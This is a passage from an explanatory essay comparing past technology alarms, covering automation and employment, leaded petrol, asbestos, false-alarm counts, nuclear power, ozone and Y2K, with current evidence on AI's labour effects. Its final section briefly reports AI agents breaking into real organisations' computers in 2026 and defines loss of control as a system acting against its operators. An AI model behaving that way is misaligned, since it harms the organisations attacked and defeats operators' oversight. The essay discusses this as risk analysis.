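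The worry returned with the computer. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group believed that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They expected that wages would then no longer work as a way to distribute income, so they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone.

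That August, Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with members from business, unions and universities. Its 1966 report concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission explained unemployment by slow growth in demand. When output per worker rises and the workforce grows, total spending has to grow fast enough to keep everyone employed. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, after a tax cut and heavy spending on the Vietnam War, and this fall supported the commission's explanation.

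Its members nevertheless recommended that the government employ people who could find no other job, and that it consider a minimum income for families. Their proposals for helping displaced workers were closer to the memorandum's than their reputation suggests.

### Why total employment recovered

The number of people a trade employs is the amount it produces multiplied by the labour each unit takes. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed for a yard of cloth. If people go on buying the same amount, half the weavers lose their jobs. But cloth now costs less to make, and competition pushes the price down, so people buy more. If they buy twice as much as before, employment returns to its original level, and if they buy three times as much, it ends up 50% higher.

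According to the economist James Bessen, an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one a century earlier, by tending seven or eight power looms instead of a single handloom. The number of weavers still rose for most of the nineteenth century, because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more as prices fell. In the twentieth century most people had enough clothes, so further price cuts no longer raised sales enough to make up for the labor saved, and textile employment shrank.

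Farming reached that limit early, since people can only eat so much. But when food becomes cheaper, families have money left for other things, which somebody has to make. Factories, shops, schools and hospitals hired the workers farms no longer needed. Building and repairing machines also takes labour, though usually less than the machines save.

The last part of the explanation is new kinds of work. Using the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade, David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940, such as conference planner or wind turbine technician. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe the process as a race between automation, which displaces people from tasks, and the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which brings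 them back. Total employment holds up as long as new tasks keep arriving.

The balance between displacement and new work has become less favourable to workers. Autor and colleagues found that automation reduced demand for labour more in the four decades after 1980 than in the four before, while the boost to demand from innovations that help workers did not grow to match. They also found that much of the new work before 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but afterwards it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, badly paid services.

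New jobs do not automatically appear in time to help the workers who lost the old ones. A weaver who lost his living at forty did not benefit from the clerical jobs his grandchildren would find. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth review two centuries of debate about machines and jobs. They conclude that predictions of permanent mass unemployment were wrong, but that the disruption was real and wages in the Industrial Revolution took decades to respond.

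### What happened to the people replaced

A country can adjust to automation even when the workers it displaces do not, as happened with telephone operators. Around 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's telephone network, one city at a time. Because cities converted at different times, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross were able to compare those that had converted with those that had not in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

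When a city switched over, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of all employment for young women, and more for teenagers. Young women who reached working age later were still just as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years after the switch, the women who had been operators at the time were more likely to have stopped working, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

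Industrial robots are a more recent example. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American districts between 1990 and 2007 by how suited their industries were to robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. They estimated a total loss of about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3% of American employment. The loss was hardly visible in national figures because it was small, but it was concentrated in places such as the car-making towns of the Midwest.

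In Germany, which uses far more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs. New jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing, and existing factory workers were no more likely to become unemployed, but factories created fewer openings for young people. Employers can cut their workforce just as effectively by leaving posts unfilled as by layoffs, which attract more attention. Much of the argument about AI is now about vacancies that never appeared.

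### AI and total employment

As of late 2026, national statistics show no sign of mass unemployment from AI. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that official figures put American unemployment at 4.0%. However, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell only because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a workforce, though, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

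Researchers who tracked jobs and earnings in more detail have also found little effect. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of American jobs had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than in the early years of the internet. It also found that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, researchers linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used the tools.

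Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, looked at unemployment benefit claims in California, the state where AI companies are most concentrated. They sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks current AI could do or speed up. Up to May 2026 there was no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in technology and professional services. In the three months to September, claims from exposed occupations fell.

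Demand for some kinds of work has clearly fallen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online freelance marketplace, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a similar pattern found by Johnston and Makridis, in which employment and pay rose on average in the more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaced workers' tasks.

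People who keep their jobs may also lose the best part of their work. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), describes a Czech subtitle translator who takes pride in deciding when two characters would switch from the formal to the informal word for "you", or in finding a joke that works in both languages. The croppers of Yorkshire would have recognised this kind of loss, which employment figures do not measure.

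### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by three Stanford economists that first appeared in August 2025. It uses monthly payroll records from the company ADP, which show who works where. The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026.

Its first finding is that there has been no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers in the same occupations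 show no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of the study gave gaps of 13% and then 16%, based on a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. On the simpler measure used now, the gap widened by four points in about a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The old 13% is not directly comparable with the new 19%.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

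The Stanford economists acknowledge that none of this proves AI is the cause. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were deciding that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used American unemployment records to show that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The rise followed interest rates closely. Once they took rates into account, whether the data came from before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

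They also looked at millions of LinkedIn profiles, because graduates who have never had a job often cannot claim unemployment benefit and so are missing from those records. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

The Stanford economists had already argued in February, in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that the interest-rate explanation does not fit a decline so concentrated among beginners. Their summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline was not just a return to normal. The gap also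 remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

They concede, however, that the gap shrinks after adjusting for occupations' education requirements, that it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and that the estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. Frank and colleagues' finding that the gap started early is a good reason to doubt that AI explains all of it. Interest rates are also a doubtful explanation for the whole gap, because it kept widening in 2026.

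In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026), Fairlie and Wu examined unemployment in June, July and August, when new graduates look for work. They expected that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show, but unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than in previous summers. Nor had it risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking did not change the result.

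Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), at the US Census Bureau, scored each college subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before ChatGPT, then tracked later graduates' work and earnings. For graduates in the most exposed subjects, *Graduating Into Disruption* puts the initial fall in employment at 5 percentage points and the initial fall in earnings at 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

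Both results can be true. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less than she would have as a programmer, and a bad year for the most exposed subjects may barely change the average for all graduates. Fairlie and Wu's survey also has a small sample of people just out of college, so it could miss a moderate effect. However, there is little sign of a wider shift into unskilled work. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not need a degree has risen slightly over three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, but it was higher as recently as 2017.

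Graduates face a worse job market than they used to. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?* uses Federal Reserve data to show that their unemployment rate has been above that of all workers since 2022, which was rare until recently. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers who made the estimate think that most of the missing workers were never hired. They also warn that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

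If AI has eliminated some entry-level jobs, the effects could grow over time. Firms get experienced workers by training beginners, so a firm that stops hiring beginners will not notice a shortage of experienced workers for years.

### Whether people could go the way of horses

Every earlier recovery depended on people being better than machines at the new tasks. Those who think this time is different doubt that people will keep that advantage. A power loom could not keep the accounts of the larger mill it made possible. An AI system that can do most office work could also do most of the new office work that lower costs create, perhaps from the first day. AI is also improving much faster than looms did. Frank and colleagues, who are sceptical about AI's effects so far, cite estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months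 since 2024.

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. Railways, for example, needed them to carry goods to and from the station. Someone looking at that record in 1900 could have concluded that fears about engines were usually misplaced. Then trucks and tractors took over the remaining tasks, and nobody found new ones that horses did better. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960.

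Economists usually reply that people differ from horses in ways that matter. People buy things as well as make them, and they sometimes want a human to do the job, as with a nurse, a priest or a footballer. They can retrain for unfamiliar work. They can also vote and own shares in the machines, so they can claim part of the gains even if their wages fall.

A more technical reply uses *comparative advantage*, the principle that you gain by specialising in what you do relatively best, even if someone else does everything better. As long as computing power is scarce, companies will use it where its advantage over people is largest and hire people for the rest. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth therefore call it nonsensical to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in every activity.

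The logic is sound, but it guarantees only that there will be something for people to do, not how much the work will pay. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks too, but farmers got rid of them when those tasks no longer covered the cost of their feed. In the model in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising as long as there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If machines can eventually do everything, wages may rise for a while and then collapse. We would expect two centuries of rising wages in either case, so we cannot tell from the record which one applies.

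The history of automation can still offer evidence about the pace of change. Companies need time to reorganise around a new machine. AT&T took decades to convert its telephone exchanges, although the equipment worked. Fairlie and Wu quote Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Sam Altman's admission that he had expected more displacement by now. Slower change would give new tasks longer to appear and let more of the adjustment happen through retirement instead of dismissal.

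Governments can also influence how many people lose out. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, proposed in November 2026 that the United States use part of the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to sending displaced workers cash, because people with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. The 1966 commission had recommended similar public jobs, but Congress never set up the permanent programme the commission wanted.

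## Alarms that proved right, and how often alarms are false

Lists of past panics seldom include warnings that came true. Experts gave early, specific warnings about leaded petrol and asbestos, but governments allowed both for decades, and both did enormous harm. A list that omits such cases cannot show that most alarms prove false, which is the second premise of the argument about AI. The closest thing to a count is a study of 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, which classified only four as false. That count has serious weaknesses, however. Fear has also caused deaths in some cases, above all that of nuclear power.

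### Leaded petrol and the deaths at Bayway

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors (GM) discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped "knock", a kind of badly timed burning that limited an engine's power. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM and its partners later formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it, and kept the word "lead" out of the name.

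Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) reports that the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturers about the danger, Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The contract later gave Ethyl a veto over what the bureau published.

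In late October 1924, five men who worked with tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and violent delirium. Of their 44 colleagues, 35 had severe symptoms. One supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from leaded petrol appeared to pose no danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel anyway.

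This alarm looked a lot like a panic. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", officials imposed sudden bans, and the owner of a rival car company joined the critics. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, blamed newspaper "hysteria" for the number of men who wrongly believed the fuel had poisoned them, and in some cases he may have been right. Several of Thierer's explanations for technopanics, including sensational journalism and commercial rivalry, would have fitted.

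### The conference of 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together for a one-day conference in Washington. The United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record Frank Howard of Ethyl arguing that the country needed better fuel and calling the additive an "apparent gift of God".

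Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated from measurements of exhaust gas in New York's streets that a person spending ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. An authority on poisons had said that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning, and many painters and printers already carried lead in their bodies. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

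Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, added that lead accumulates slowly and rarely causes striking symptoms. A factory could take precautions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find another way to stop engine knock. Alcohol was already known to work. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) suggests that the companies passed it over because it would have been much less profitable.

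Kehoe replied that the industry could not throw away such a useful product because of opinions, and that the question should be settled "solely on the basis of facts". He promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. He also reported that men he had tested in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol, had about as much lead in their urine and faeces as men who handled the fuel. Kehoe thought this meant the amounts were unimportant. David Edsall of Harvard thought Kehoe must have made a technical error or overlooked some exposure, because most people tested by careful laboratories had no lead in their excretions.

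Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists. They examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers, garage workers and a comparison group that used unleaded petrol. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, as long as regulations controlled how people handled the fuel. But it also warned that longer use might lead to chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and it urged Congress to pay for further research. The government never followed this advice. Ethyl and the scientists it employed did the research instead, with Kehoe in charge.

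### Fifty years of waiting for facts

For decades Kehoe maintained that lead was a normal part of the human body and harmless below a fairly high level in the blood. Very few independent scientists had the money to test this. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, contrasts Kehoe with the geochemist Clair Patterson, who finally did. Patterson had become expert at measuring tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, and in 1965 he argued that the amounts Kehoe called normal were typical only of a polluted world. By the 1970s independent researchers had shown that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the Industrial Revolution.

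The critics of 1925 did not foresee the most important harm, which was to children's intelligence. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low lead exposure reduced children's IQ first appeared in 1979. Kehoe's standard therefore meant waiting 54 years, and for most of that time the industry that stood to lose from such evidence paid for nearly all the research.

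By the mid-1970s American cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports a national survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health officials now recommend follow-up at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

The American phase-out began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other pollution. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate it, and the industry fought these rules in court and lost. As the amount of lead in petrol fell, so did the amount in Americans' blood. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

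McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. They calculated this from blood surveys, records of petrol use and earlier studies of lead and IQ, so its accuracy depends on those sources, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. In Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024), McFarland describes a later estimate that lead also changed the population's personality, including its levels of neuroticism.

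A much-quoted global estimate of the savings from ending leaded petrol is less reliable. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expected the change to save $2.44 trillion and prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The dollar figure comes from a 2010 study and includes savings from lower crime, but researchers still disagree about how much crime lead caused.

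### Asbestos

Warnings about asbestos came even earlier. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of lung disease after working with asbestos. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom.

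The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) concludes a volume on when the first credible warning of each hazard came and when the authorities acted. British authorities took more than thirty years to act on the first such warning about asbestos. After a survey found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined, the government introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for certain factory processes. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had only lived near the mines.

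Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, and it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. An article on the environmental news site edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, puts the disease's wider toll at hundreds of thousands of deaths.

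### A count of false alarms

Leaded petrol and asbestos show that some alarms are right, but a critic could call these examples hand-picked. The European Environment Agency (EEA) faced this objection over its 2001 volume, in which every case study was a *false negative*, a real danger that people dismissed or acted on too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of *false positives*, rules made over a danger that turned out to be minor or nonexistent, but received none they considered suitable.

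Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the EEA's second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

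A case counted as a false positive if a government had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, the researchers consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national bodies, and finally individual studies. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

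| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is too uncertain or disputed to rule out harm | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | The activity was hazardous, and people or nature were exposed | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm, but governments took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
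| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Governments acted, and the suspected risk was not there | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false positives was the warning of a flu epidemic that never came. In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before doctors noticed a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December the authorities knew of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

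American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people. They delayed approving food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after early animal studies suggested it might be harmful. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to damage the crop as badly as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage.

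Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them. Nobody could have known in the spring of 1976 that the virus would disappear. But at a meeting that March, one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

### How far to trust the count

The researchers rejected 84 claims of false alarm, but that doesn't mean all 84 alarms were right. They found a real risk in only 28 cases, less than a third of the full list. Among the cases with a clear verdict, real risks outnumber false alarms by seven to one, but most cases on the list had no clear verdict.

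The definition also excludes some fears that were plainly false. Large studies found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. That alarm does not count as a false positive because no government restricted the vaccine, although many British parents refused it. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would also be wrong, because one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured women.

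In the most serious criticism, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the study labels highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or statistical associations as proof of cause. With such criteria, researchers would find few false positives even if there were many. False alarms are also hard to confirm, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. At the time of the 2013 update, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

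Some of the undecided cases look clearer now. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. But the undecided cases also include BSE, or "mad cow disease", whose human form has killed 178 people in Britain. Far more people had feared for their lives, so the danger was real but exaggerated, and no single label describes it well.

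Neither side was neutral. The EEA volume that contains the 2013 update also includes *More or less precaution?*, a chapter that defends the precautionary principle and attributes much of the opposition to vested interests. On the other side, most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, one of which was published by a group partly funded by industry. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies cry "false alarm" as a deliberate strategy.

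Their count also provides little evidence about most of the fears in the usual lists of panics. It covers health and the environment, not novels, video games or jobs, and two of the four false positives concerned natural diseases, not technologies. Because it started from cases that critics had already named, and so left out others such as leaded petrol, it cannot give the share of all alarms that prove false. These limits leave open how such a count should change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

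The study shows that a published list of false alarms can be badly wrong, even if Cox is right about many of the borderline cases. Critics had listed PCBs (a family of toxic industrial chemicals), the effect of second-hand smoke on lung cancer, and the thinning of the ozone layer as false alarms, but all three dangers were real.

### When fear does the damage

Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms tend to do less harm than missed dangers, because governments can quickly reverse an unnecessary rule. Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample. Coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A fear that keeps coal plants running in place of reactors can therefore kill many people without anyone noticing which deaths it caused.

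In the United States, fear was only part of the reason for the decline. It began before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though critics often date it from then. Utilities ordered just 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter safety rules after the accident then made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build.

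The connection is clearer in Germany and Japan, which shut down working reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of Germany's lost nuclear power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that electricity became more expensive and people heated their homes less, which they estimated caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities by 2014. The evacuation around Fukushima contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people, while the government has attributed one death to radiation. Some of the evacuation was necessary, but parts of it probably did more harm than staying would have.

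Hansen and Tickner do not accept nuclear power as a false positive, because a major accident is possible, nobody has settled what to do with the waste, and reactors are expensive. Accidents and waste are real hazards. High cost is a reason not to build reactors, but it doesn't make them dangerous, so critics can fairly object to how the study classified this case.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws a general argument from cases like these. A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objects that regulation and inaction can also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. Its guidance seems clear only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others. For example, people easily picture a reactor accident, but few picture the deaths from coal smoke when coal plants replace a closed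 reactor.

By this argument, governments should compare the risks on both sides, and the comparison does not always favour the new technology. Rejecting leaded petrol in 1925 would have meant using alcohol or less powerful engines, whereas closing a reactor in Germany in 2011 meant burning more coal. Sunstein also makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he favours precautions against the worst outcome, as long as people also consider what the precautions cost. Anyone who uses Sunstein's argument against rules for AI would have to explain why this exception does not apply.

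### The ozone layer and the Year 2000 bug

When people act on a warning and the harm never comes, it is hard to tell whether they prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. The result is the *prevention paradox*, in which a successful response to a real danger makes the original warning look mistaken. (Epidemiologists use the same term for something else.)

After his work on leaded petrol, Midgley helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), safe and stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any such loss. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements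 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health. Kehoe had promised much the same for leaded petrol fifty years earlier.

This time the evidence came within about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont announced the following year that it would stop making CFCs. Chlorine in the stratosphere has since fallen, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UNEP estimate that the treaty prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those numbers depend on a model of a world without the treaty, but the Antarctic measurements leave little doubt about the danger. Yet by 1994 the book *Eco-Sanity* was presenting ozone loss as a false alarm,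 which is why ozone loss is one of the 88 cases.

The Year 2000 bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down a machine. Governments and companies spent a few hundred billion dollars finding and repairing faulty programs. Very little happened on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that consultants had created a panic to make money. edie reports that the EEA considered the bug a possible false positive worth examining in future, but it was not among the 88 cases.

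Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Y2K bug but had few serious problems, as did the many small firms that made no preparations. This is better evidence for sceptics than the uneventful new year alone. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that, for many systems, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper.

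Engineers who did the repairs reply that they found faults that would have stopped important systems, and that some faults they missed did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. They add that countries that spent little often depended less on old software of their own, and benefited from programs that international suppliers had already paid to repair.

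The comparison with Italy is good evidence that many organisations spent too much, especially on checking equipment that hardly used dates. It is much weaker evidence about the large banks, whose old programs used dates every day to calculate interest and payments. Almost all of these banks had repaired their programs by the end of 1999, so there was no comparable group of unrepaired banks to show what would have happened without the repairs.

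## Fears of AI misuse and loss of control

Past panics over media are a poor guide to two of the gravest fears about AI, because a novel or a radio serial can do harm only through its audience, while an AI agent can break into a computer without one. These fears are *misuse*, in which people use AI to attack others, for instance by hacking a hospital, and *loss of control*, in which the system acts against its operators' instructions. Physics, biology and engineering offer better precedents, because serious people in those fields predicted catastrophes that never came. Their predictions failed for very different reasons, few of which apply to AI. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers several times, so the behaviour people feared exists, although the known damage has been limited.

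### Catastrophes that scientists feared

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first test. Burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so any reaction would die out. They found that this held even under pessimistic assumptions, but still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

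A calculation can remove a fear only if it includes everything important, and bomb designers later left something out. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

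Physicists also used calculations to answer fears about particle colliders. In 1999 some people worried that a new collider on Long Island, which smashes gold nuclei together, would create a black hole or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon with comparable energy for billions of years without destroying it.

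The fear returned in 2008 with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and the safety argument based on cosmic rays had a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates would fly straight through the Earth, but a black hole made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black holes and have survived. Toby Ord and two other philosophers cautioned in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when experts put a risk at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the experts' argument is probably much larger.

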